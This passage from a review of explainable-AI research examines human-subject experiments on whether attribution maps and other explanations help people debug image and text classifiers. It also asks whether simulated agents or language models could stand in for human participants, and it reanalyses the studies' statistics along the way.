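The 2023 study involved 43 people with some machine-learning experience, but the researchers excluded one for misunderstanding the directions. In the first task, participants compared two copies of ResNet-18, a small image network, that were meant to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one on correct labels and the other with cars, vans and trucks as the positive class, so the second had learned to detect the wrong vehicles. Participants studied 32 images with both models' predictions, then answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to classify a new image correctly and three about which one a company should deploy.

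The second task used only the sound model. Participants saw an image and the model's prediction, and had to say whether blurring a large part of the image would change the prediction. They answered 12 of these questions, again after studying 32 examples.

Judging by the number of written replies, five of the seven groups had six people each, one had five and one had seven. The table gives each group's percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the p-value for the comparison with the group that got no explanations.

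| Explanation | When people saw it | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Learning only | 80.0 (0.074) | 65.3 (0.459) |
| Grad-CAM | Learning only | 68.6 (0.906) | 63.1 (0.438) |
| Oracle | Learning only | 72.2 (0.518) | 54.2 (0.740) |
| SmoothGrad | Throughout | 48.9 (0.010) | 63.3 (0.398) |
| Grad-CAM | Throughout | 66.7 (0.875) | 58.3 (0.867) |
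| Oracle | Throughout | 75.6 (0.249) | 68.1 (0.171) |

Because they made six comparisons on each task, the researchers lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. No result met it. The harmful effect of showing SmoothGrad maps throughout came closest, with a p-value of 0.010, but that figure overstates the evidence. The reported p-values match a calculation that treats all the answers as independent, although each group's answers came from only a few people. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the p-value for the harmful effect rises to about 0.18.

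The paper doesn't test the 31-point difference between the two SmoothGrad groups. With the same correlation, its p-value would be about 0.02, but it is the largest of the 21 pairwise differences among the seven groups. On the blur task, the timing of the SmoothGrad maps made almost no difference. So this experiment doesn't establish that maps help people learn about a model but distract them during a test, though the idea is worth a larger experiment.

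The participants' comments suggest why the timing of explanations could matter. Of the 18 people who saw explanations only while learning, seven said they had compared new images with similar examples. Of the 18 who saw explanations throughout, just one said this, and three described only how they had read the explanations. People who see an explanation of the new image may concentrate on interpreting it and forget how the model treated similar images.

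The oracle results are more surprising, because in the first task the oracle maps always revealed the answer. If a model detected a train or bus, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if there was no vehicle in the image. If the model detected nothing, the map highlighted some other object. When the two models agreed, the more confident one had the brighter highlight. But people who had these maps throughout still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, perhaps because nobody had told them how to read the maps. One of the six described a rule close to the real one, while another thought one of the models looked for "smooth lines".

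Im and colleagues' results give little support for their conclusion that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, and none in the case of real attribution maps, the kind a developer could use. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned the false detections of cars, compared with one of the six without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only three of the 24 people with real attribution maps mentioned them.

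On the blur task, people without maps gave better descriptions. Five of the six mentioned that a prediction of "no train or bus" never changed after blurring, compared with three of the 24 people who had SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps (exact test, p ≈ 0.002). The maps may have drawn people's attention to details and away from a simple pattern. One Grad-CAM user, for instance, thought the model looked for streaks of similar colour. But people with maps had more to write about, so they may have noticed the pattern without mentioning it.

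Their scores on the blur questions were no lower. The group without maps scored only 56.9 per cent, which is odd. Half of the test images contained no train or bus, so if the model classified most of them correctly, participants should have been able to answer about half the questions from the pattern alone. Guessing the rest would have brought their score to about 75 per cent.

### Naming features, guessing outputs and editing texts

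Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked people to name the features a network used and to predict its output. They recruited 64 people with a technical background and used VGG-16, trained to recognise 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 pictures, participants looked at 12 similar examples and predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse. Half of the participants saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the picture whose result they were predicting.

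The maps clearly affected which features people mentioned. With maps, 83.9 per cent of those features were ones that a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 per cent without maps. The maps had a much smaller effect on people's predictions, which were right 60.7 per cent of the time with maps and 55.1 per cent without (p = 0.045).

Neither score is good. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent. Participants seem to have relied largely on whether they could see the animal themselves. According to the paper's accuracy figures, they answered "yes" for 73 per cent of the pictures with the animal and 47 per cent of those without it. They answered "yes" almost as often when the network did not report the animal (63 per cent) as when it did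 (66 per cent). These figures combine people with and without maps, so they don't show whether maps helped with the network's mistakes, which matter most in debugging.

The rise in the share of localised features, from 54.6 to 83.9 per cent, also meant that the share of general properties such as colour, contrast and background fell from 45.4 to 16.1 per cent. A developer whose network relies on image blur might therefore be less likely to think of blur after seeing the maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues raise this concern, but they can't tell whether the maps drew people away from general properties or just gave them more parts of the animal to mention. They also didn't check whether the network used the features people named.

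An editing task separated good explanations from useless ones better than a prediction task did. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 online workers studied models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify only about 60 per cent of such reviews correctly, while the models got nearly 90 per cent right, so participants had few reliable expectations of their own. For each review, they first guessed the model's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident without changing what the review said about the stay. After each edit, they saw the model's new prediction.

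Everyone worked on 20 training reviews and ten test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. People in the explanation groups saw highlighted words on the training reviews but not on the test reviews. Each group had about 25 people. One model was linear, adding up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses, % | Predictions reversed in training, % | Predictions reversed in test, % |
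|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| Linear, the model's own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| BERT, weights from a linear imitation | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| BERT, the same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, even for the linear model. But Integrated Gradients helped people reverse more of BERT's predictions while they could see the highlights, and the linear model's own weights helped much more. Most of that benefit disappeared in the test, although people who had trained with the linear model's weights still lowered its confidence by about three points more than the control group. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5 per cent level in its text, but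 its table of effects lists only p < 0.1, with an interval that includes zero.

The cue words made the clearest lasting difference. To find them, Arora and colleagues ran BERT on about 13,700 further reviews and trained a linear model to imitate its predictions, which it matched 88.2 per cent of the time. They then listed the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class. In the test, when the list was no longer on the screen, people who had seen it reversed about 19 percentage points more of the predictions than the control group did.

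The list summarises thousands of predictions, far more than anyone could inspect in 90 minutes. It also helped people without making them better at guessing the model's output. This may be because guessing the output requires weighing all the evidence in a review, while reversing it may take only a few words that push the model the other way. Arora and colleagues make the same argument for their editing task.

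Debugging is often more like editing than guessing. A developer who suspects that "my husband" makes a review look fake can change it to "we" and check the prediction. If the prediction changes even though the description of the hotel hasn't, the developer has evidence that the model relies on something irrelevant. The experiment didn't ask participants to judge whether the model was fit to use, so it provides evidence only about finding weaknesses.

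### How many examples does a search need?

A random sample may contain no example of the fault, as with the word "movie" in the film reviews. If a fraction $p$ of all examples shows the fault, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen examples include at least one of them is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Examples that show the fault | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Examples needed for 95% |
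|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 299 |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% | 87% | 149 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% | 59 |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | >99% | >99% | 14 |

If a fault shows in 2 per cent of examples, someone who inspects 20 examples will probably not see it, however good the explanations are. Someone who inspects 100 has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A 95 per cent chance requires 149 examples, which takes about an hour and a quarter at half a minute each.

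These figures are optimistic because people may overlook the fault when it appears. If they notice it in only half of the affected examples, $p$ effectively falls from 2 to 1 per cent, and the chance of finding the fault is 18 per cent with 20 examples and 63 per cent with 100.

Seeing a fault once may also not be enough to recognise a pattern. The chance of seeing a fault that affects 2 per cent of examples at least twice is 6 per cent with 20 examples and 60 per cent with 100. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) observed this difficulty in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, when they gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to find faults in a bird classifier. The classifier had labelled a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker. Only two people suggested a plausible cause, and the others said they had no similar mistakes to compare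 it with.

Reading explanations also takes time. Suppose a person can inspect 100 predictions without maps or 50 with maps in the same period. For a rare fault, the maps are worth the time only if they make people about twice as likely to notice it in an affected example. An experiment that gives both groups the same number of examples and no time limit does not account for the extra time.

Choosing better examples can help people find a fault more than searching for longer. Suppose that 2 per cent of pictures show the fault, and the model misclassifies half of those and 10 per cent of all pictures. One in ten of its mistakes then shows the fault, so 20 randomly chosen mistakes have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one such picture, compared with 33 per cent for 20 pictures chosen at random from the whole set. But inspecting mistakes fails if the model gets the right answer for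 the wrong reason, because those pictures aren't among its mistakes.

The budgets in the human-subject experiments varied widely:

| Study | Examples | Explanations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, repairing a text classifier | 10 posts per round | One for each post | 3.6 minutes per round on average |
| Kulesza and colleagues | 1,195 messages | For any prediction | 30 minutes |
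| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 12 for each of 14 pictures | One for each example | Planned for at most 40 minutes |
| Arora and colleagues | 30 reviews, each edited about 7.5 times | For 20 of the reviews | 90 minutes |
| Im and colleagues | 32 per task | For the examples, or for the questions too | No limit reported |
| Balayn and colleagues | No fixed number | Several kinds, for single pictures and whole classes | 1 hour |

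None of the studies in the table randomly assigned people to different budgets, so they don't directly test how much people gain from more examples or more time. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and listed the factors they varied. The list includes neither the number of examples nor the time allowed, though it omits some of the rarest factors. The closest factor listed is the number of training sessions in studies that used maps to teach people to classify images themselves.

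Im and colleagues suggest people might have done better with more than 32 examples, but didn't test this. More examples could also be counterproductive if people stop looking at them properly. When Alqaraawi and colleagues showed many examples in pilot studies, participants tended to look at only a random few, so the researchers chose 12 as a compromise. The formula assumes that people inspect all $n$ examples, so for large $n$ it probably overstates what a tired tester would find.

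### Do experienced people find more faults?

Balayn and colleagues planted several faults in their bird classifier, a ResNet that distinguished ten species. For example, every Gila woodpecker in the training pictures appeared with a cactus. Practitioners could look at SmoothGrad maps or short text labels that crowd workers had given to the highlighted areas. They could also see summaries of the features that went with each species, search for a feature such as "cactus", and look up how an expert would recognise each bird.

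Participants who had worked with image models before generally found more faults than those who hadn't. Participants got one point for identifying a fault and a suitable fix, and half a point for the fault alone. They averaged 3.5 points, and some experienced participants scored as high as 7. Some less experienced participants found one fault or none, because they didn't know where to start or what kind of fix to consider.

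However, three of the seven most experienced people also found fewer than two faults. They had a different idea of debugging from the one the tool was built for, and didn't want to examine the features the model had learned. The researchers left these three out of their charts, which makes experience look more useful than it was. Familiarity also led most of the experienced people to stick to attribution maps, while the less experienced moved more readily between maps and summaries.

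Participants were worst at finding faults where the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them. Most people started from a table of the model's mistakes, where such faults don't appear. Some found one by accident while investigating a mistake, but participants generally didn't consider that a right answer could have a wrong reason until the researchers prompted them.

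People also stopped too early. After looking at a few pictures, one participant decided that the model relied too much on colour. They then found support for this in pictures of other species, but didn't work out which colours or species were affected or look for other faults. Others assumed that highlighted features must be relevant if the model had classified the picture correctly and irrelevant if it hadn't. This assumption is dangerous in debugging, because someone who made it would accept a highlighted cactus as relevant whenever the model recognised a Gila woodpecker.

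The study is useful for showing how professionals search, but it can't show that explanations helped them find more faults. Every participant had explanations, and after the free search the researchers discussed four specific failures with each of them. The researchers compare the results with earlier interviews in which practitioners had fewer kinds of explanation, but that wasn't a controlled comparison. The study also had no sound model on which to measure false alarms.

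### Does it help to let people intervene?

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) compared static explanations with ones that people could change. Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept a bird classifier's label. The classifier labels a photograph by matching patches of it with patches of training images. In the static condition, people saw the label and five training images with the matching patches marked. In the interactive condition, they could also choose which patches of the photograph the classifier used, then see its new label and explanation.

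People were right 73.57 per cent of the time with interactive explanations and 72.68 per cent with static ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about −5 to +6 percentage points. The true interval is probably wider, because this calculation treats 70 sets of 20 decisions as if each came from a different person. Still, a very large benefit from interactivity seems unlikely on this task. In both conditions, people accepted about 86 per cent of correct labels and rejected about 60 per cent of wrong ones.

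The results depended on what happened when people intervened:

| Original label | After the person chose new patches | Correct decisions about the original label, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Label stayed the same | 90.80 |
| Correct | Label changed to a wrong one | 75.21 |
| Wrong | Label stayed the same | 52.55 |
| Wrong | Label changed to another wrong one | 62.11 |
| Wrong | Label changed to the correct one | 65.43 |

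People seem to have taken a stable label as a sign that the classifier was right. This helped them accept correct labels but made them less likely to reject wrong ones. When the label changed, they became more suspicious, whether or not the original label was correct. Photographs weren't randomly assigned to have stable or changing labels, and labels probably changed more easily for difficult photographs, so the differences aren't purely the effect of seeing a change.

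Nguyen and colleagues suggest that intervening helped little because the birds were usually clearly visible and in the centre of the photograph, so the classifier was already using the right part of the image. People also intervened only about twice per photograph. In the hotel-review experiment, people made about 7.5 edits to each text, but every group could edit the reviews, including the control group, so that experiment didn't test the benefit of interaction either.

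For debugging, the more useful test would be to let people check the same suspicion by altering many examples. Someone who turns off the background in a hundred photographs can tell whether the classifier relies on backgrounds in general, which they couldn't learn from a single photograph. Balayn and colleagues offered a search of roughly this kind, but only half of their participants used it.

### Which factors mattered across 68 studies?

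Müller's review, published in a journal in 2025, is based on a literature search from February 2024. It covers studies that measured people's performance with real attribution maps of images and excludes those that measured only trust or satisfaction. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with no explanation. Maps helped in at least one respect in 55 per cent of those 47, did harm in 30 per cent, and made no difference in 70 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could count in several categories.

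These percentages show that the results are mixed, but they are a poor measure of how much maps help, since they count a large benefit the same as a tiny one. The review also set no minimum standard of quality for the studies it included, and only about half of them reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

The task made a large difference. Maps helped more often when people had to work out what a model was doing than when they had to classify the images themselves. A developer's question about a model belongs to the first kind, which is encouraging, but the results varied there too. Müller's best example is three experiments, published by Colin and colleagues in 2022, in which people had to predict a network's output. Maps helped when the network had learned a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when it kept confusing two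 similar species of fox, probably because the maps for right and wrong predictions looked almost identical.

Müller's review concludes that the evidence for benefits is most consistent for finding faults and biases. This is the review's most important claim for debugging, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, because two of the supporting studies, the 2020 dog experiment by Adebayo and colleagues and the bird study by Balayn and colleagues, had no condition without explanations. Colin and colleagues' result is stronger because they compared maps with no maps.

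The result also depended on whether the model was right. The published version of *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) says that accuracy "strongly modulated the outcomes". Maps were generally more useful for wrong predictions when people had to judge the model, but helped mainly with correct ones when people had to classify the image. The type of fault also mattered, for instance in the 2020 dog experiment.

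The choice of attribution method had "surprisingly little impact", according to both versions of the review. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with some of the review's own figures. Of the 38 studies that used more than one kind of map, 18 found that performance differed between the maps, nine found that it didn't, and the other 11 made no comparison. Müller points out that the differences were most prominent in an unusual task, where people had to recognise an object from only the pieces of a picture that the method had selected, so the choice of method necessarily mattered.

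The choice of attribution method sometimes also matters for finding faults. In one of the reviewed studies, people could tell that a model relied on an artefact when they had Grad-CAM maps, but did no better than chance with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients also gave the worst results in the 2020 dog experiment. It therefore seems too early to treat the methods as interchangeable for debugging.

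In several studies, people did about as well with distorted or badly placed attribution maps as with normal ones. In one, well-placed maps made people agree with the model whether or not it was right.

Attribution maps did worse than other kinds of explanation or extended versions of the maps in 76 per cent of the 25 studies that compared them. That figure may overstate the alternatives' advantage, because about half of the publications in the review used their human study to evaluate a new technique, and researchers are more likely to publish a new technique if it does better than existing ones.

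The review offers little evidence about participants because few studies compared different kinds of people. At least 62 per cent of the studies used laypeople, and only one tested the effect of domain expertise. In that study, more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. The colours mattered more for the less experienced, who did better with ordinary heat maps than with maps that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present. The radiologists were diagnosing fractures, so it is still unknown whether their expertise would help them notice that an X-ray model relies on a hospital tag.

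## Can simulated users or automatic scores replace human subjects?

To test four explanation methods on five faults with four inspection budgets, researchers would need 80 groups of people. With 385 people in each group, enough to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent correct, that comes to 30,800 participants. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, paid online workers $2.50 for a task of about 20 minutes. At that rate the participants would cost $77,000, and specialists such as radiologists far more. Most studies therefore test only a few explanation methods, and researchers have looked for ways to screen the others without people.

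### Training an algorithm to do the participant's task

Chen and colleagues train a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to answer the questions that researchers would ask people in a study. One case comes from the census experiment by Kaur and colleagues, who planted a fault in the data by giving some high earners a false age of 38. The agent has to decide whether an income model was trained on data with this fault.

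The researchers first generate the questions by repeatedly sampling the census data, planting the fault in about half of the samples, and training a model on each one. A question is a set of records with one model's predictions and explanations. The researchers know the answer because they know which samples they corrupted.

They then train the agent on up to 1,000 questions with their answers. The agent is a neural network that turns each record and its explanation into a list of numbers, adds up the lists for the whole set, and computes a verdict from the total. They measure its accuracy on 250 new questions. They train a separate agent for each kind of explanation, plus one that sees no explanations, so differences in accuracy should reflect the information each agent received.

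To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues gave the same task to 80 online workers, 20 in each condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. They saw scatter plots that combined the explanations for 1,000 records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | Agent, 1 record | Agent, 10 records | Agent, 100 records | Agent, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
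|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2 | 84.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 64.8 | 87.7 | 100 | 100 | 64.4 |
| LIME | 55.2 | 56.9 | 64.5 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Predictions only | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

People did significantly better with SHAP or the GAM than with LIME or predictions alone, and the agents also did best with those two. Unlike Kaur and colleagues' sessions, this experiment had a control group. Its results are some evidence that SHAP and GAM plots help people notice the false ages. About half of the models were sound, so participants couldn't do well just by suspecting every model.

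But the practice questions taught participants what this fault looks like, whereas Kaur's data scientists had to form a suspicion themselves. The advantage over the control group also looks inflated, because that group scored well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which the paper doesn't explain. The scores of participants with SHAP had a standard deviation of 27 points, about twice what chance would produce if everyone were equally good at the task, so evidently only some of them learned to read the plots.

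The agents' perfect scores seem to depend on a stronger fault than the original. Kaur and colleagues had changed the age of 10 per cent of high earners, but Chen and colleagues found that changing 30 per cent gave plots much more like the published ones. In a separate test with 1,000 records per question, when the fault affected 10 per cent, agents given SHAP were right 82 per cent of the time and agents given the GAM 75 per cent, though both figures varied widely between runs. When it affected 20 or 30 per cent, both kinds of agent were always right.

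Chen and colleagues tried two other tasks. One was to say whether increasing a particular feature would increase a model's output. With LIME, the agent was right 99.7 per cent of the time and people 69.4 per cent. Otherwise, the agent was right at most 64.9 per cent of the time and people at most 48.6 per cent. In the other task, forward simulation, LIME was again best for the agent, as it had been for people in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal.

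This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only large differences. With 20 people per group and scores as variable as those in the census task, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points. Chen and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to ignore small differences between agents.

### What can an agent's success or failure show?

Let $A^*$ be the highest average accuracy that anyone could reach on a set of questions from the information on the screen. Then

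$$A_{\text{agent}} \le A^*, \qquad A_{\text{people}} \le A^*$$

If the agent does well, $A^*$ must be high, so the explanations contain the evidence, but people may still be unable to extract it. Suppose an attribution method made one corner pixel slightly darker whenever the model was faulty. An agent could learn to answer perfectly, but nobody looking at the map would notice the change. The LIME results in the census task are a milder example. The agent was right 75.9 per cent of the time, while people did no better than guessing. The Explainer Divergence Score of Cardozo and colleagues has the same limitation.

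An agent may fail because the explanations lack the necessary evidence, in which case people would fail too, or because the agent is a poor learner. Chen and colleagues tried an agent that joined the lists of numbers end to end instead of adding them up. With SHAP explanations for 100 records, it was right only 57.9 per cent of the time, but with 4.5 times as much training data it reached 99.5 per cent. A researcher who had stopped at the first figure might have dropped SHAP from the human study, so it seems wise to try several kinds of agent, and more data, before rejecting an explanation method.

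An agent also can't reveal whether people will misread a study's instructions, because it never reads them. In Chen and colleagues' pilot studies, the instructions explained what positive and negative importance scores meant. Several participants mistook this for a strategy for answering the questions and didn't learn from the feedback. The researchers shortened this part of the instructions for the main study.

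Chen and colleagues also simulated part of the 2020 dog experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, using models trained on random labels. An agent given the photographs and predicted breeds detected the fault more than 95 per cent of the time. Agents given the photographs and attribution maps, but no predictions, were right 50 to 65 per cent of the time. This fits the human results, since participants had rejected the model mainly because it named the wrong breeds. Chen and colleagues couldn't recreate the spurious backgrounds because the code wasn't available, so they didn't test the one faulty model for which the maps had mattered.

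### Do mathematical scores predict what people understand?

Researchers can compute a score for an attribution map in seconds, without training an agent. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak relation between such scores and people's accuracy, but they tested only scores that measure how well a map marks the object. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scores of several kinds.

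Researchers randomly assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with their attribution maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and predicted whether it would label each of six further photographs correctly.

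| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about individual photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Scores on which the method did best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, but Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy best, by about 0.4 standard deviations over Guided Backpropagation users and 0.6 over LIME users. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its display. Everyone could see the original photograph above the map, but the Grad-CAM display also showed it clearly under the map, while the LIME display showed it there only faintly and the Guided Backpropagation display didn't show it there at all.

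Kares and colleagues then tested whether people made smaller errors on classes whose maps had better scores. The next table shows how many percentage points the error changed for a one-unit rise in each score. An asterisk marks results the paper reports as significant.

| Score | What it measures | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Class probability as the most important pixels turn black | Lower | 2.4 | 43.4* | 24.3* |
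| Insertion | Class probability as those pixels return to a blurred picture | Higher | −6.9 | 0.5 | 9.5* |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between pixel scores and class probability as pixels return | Higher | −5.5 | 32.4* | −0.9 |
| Localisation | Share of the map inside a box around the object | Higher | −13.8* | −17.8* | −5.4 |
| Sensitivity | Change in the map after a slight change to the picture | Lower | −305.6* | −1.6 | −95.0* |
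| Entropy | How evenly the map is spread | Lower | −15.3* | 9.0* | −1.4 |
| Sparseness | How concise the map is | Lower, according to the paper | 14.0 | −46.3* | −13.3* |

Deletion scores range from 0 to 1, and with Guided Backpropagation a rise of 0.1 went with an error about 4.3 points larger. This result and the significant results for localisation were in the expected direction. But people made larger errors with LIME maps that had better insertion scores, and smaller errors with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that were less stable.

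Some of these surprising results probably come from interpreting the sparseness score backwards. If a lower score means a more concise map, then sparseness and entropy rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. Sparseness is usually higher for maps concentrated in a few pixels, and Guided Backpropagation, whose maps consist mostly of edges, has the highest score. If the paper has the direction backwards, its two surprising results for sparseness mean that people did better with more concise maps, as the researchers expected.

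Every score has only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical models allow for differences between people, but not for differences between classes other than the score. If people misjudged two or three classes for an unrelated reason, any score that happened to be unusual for those classes would appear to matter. If classes were the unit of analysis, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant. The expected relations are therefore as doubtful as the surprising ones, and the study gives no good reason to use any of the seven scores in place of people.

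The study also had no group without maps and no planted faults, so it can't show whether maps help people debug.

### Can a language model predict as a person would?

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared feature attributions with explanations that language models wrote for their own answers. They used GPT-5-mini, a language model, in place of human subjects, and measured how much each explanation helped it predict a model's answer to another question about the same passage.

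The researchers used three small open models and 1,204 pairs of questions. They put the attributions into words by naming the sentence or word that had most influenced the answer. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
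| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning seems to have come from information about the passage rather than about the model. When GPT-5-mini received Llama's reasoning but predicted the other two models' answers, its accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points. In one example, the reasoning noted that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which nearly answers the follow-up question about when that office was founded.

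The results for attributions are also hard to apply to people. Rewording removed most of the benefit of the sentence attributions, even though the rewriter was told to keep to the same evidence. People might be less sensitive to wording. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the three original ones and tested whether explanations helped them do so. The results mostly agreed with GPT-5-mini's for step-by-step reasoning, but the agreement was weak or negative for attributions in fixed wording. The paper therefore shows which explanations helped GPT-5-mini, but not how closely its predictions match human ones.

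The same researchers had compared language models with people in January, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). In that study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of a related answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

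Language models benefited far more from explanations than people did in the same kind of task. The stronger of two predictors gained about 15 percentage points and the weaker about 30, averaged over explanations from three models. On the questions that people had answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A researcher who relied on the language models would have expected a large benefit that people didn't get. These were written explanations, so the gap might be different for attributions.

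### Can a language model at least rank explanations?

A stand-in could still be useful if it put explanations in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, set out when this should work. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. If people do better with one explanation than another, the language model is certain to agree about the order when

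$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose people score 60 with attribution maps and 55 without, while a language model scores 92 and 85. The model's scores are too high by 32 and 30 points. These errors differ by only 2 points, less than the 5-point gap between the groups of people, so the order is right. If the model instead scores 85 and 88, its errors are 25 and 33, which differ by 8 points, and the order is reversed. Keeping the errors similar enough is demanding in debugging experiments, where the difference between two groups of people is often only a few points.

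Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on versions of five human studies. In the study closest to debugging, by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and retrained the model. One group saw charts of the data and its quality problems, another saw SHAP feature importance and decision rules, and a third saw both. The group that saw both improved accuracy the most, and the group that saw only SHAP and rules improved it the least. Kenny and colleagues gave each language model five attempts at the same task and repeated this 100 times per condition.

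Twelve of the 14 language models had a positive rank correlation with the human order, but only five had a confidence interval entirely above zero. Three of the six ways to order three conditions give a positive correlation, so a model that ranked them at random would have a 50% chance of getting one. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human order, although Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that some of the human differences were small. These results are weak support for using language models to choose between explanations in a repair task.

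*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reproduced most conclusions of one human study of explanations, but the results depended on the language model and on whether it had a memory of earlier questions. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test concept explanations at scale and presents these tests as a guide to which human studies are worth running. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues found that when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning, human and model answers clearly differed, even for a model trained on data from psychology experiments. They recommend checking language models against people in every new application.

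That recommendation removes much of the saving, but not all of it. Researchers who wanted to compare 80 conditions could test a few with people, check whether a language model ranked those in the same order and, if it did, use it to choose which others to test next. They would need to plant new faults, because a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the wolf classifier that relied on snow, so the model could name the snow without using the attribution map. In another of their tasks, learning how drinking affects blood alcohol, Kenny and colleagues gave the features meaningless names and made up new relationships between them so that the language models couldn't answer from memory.
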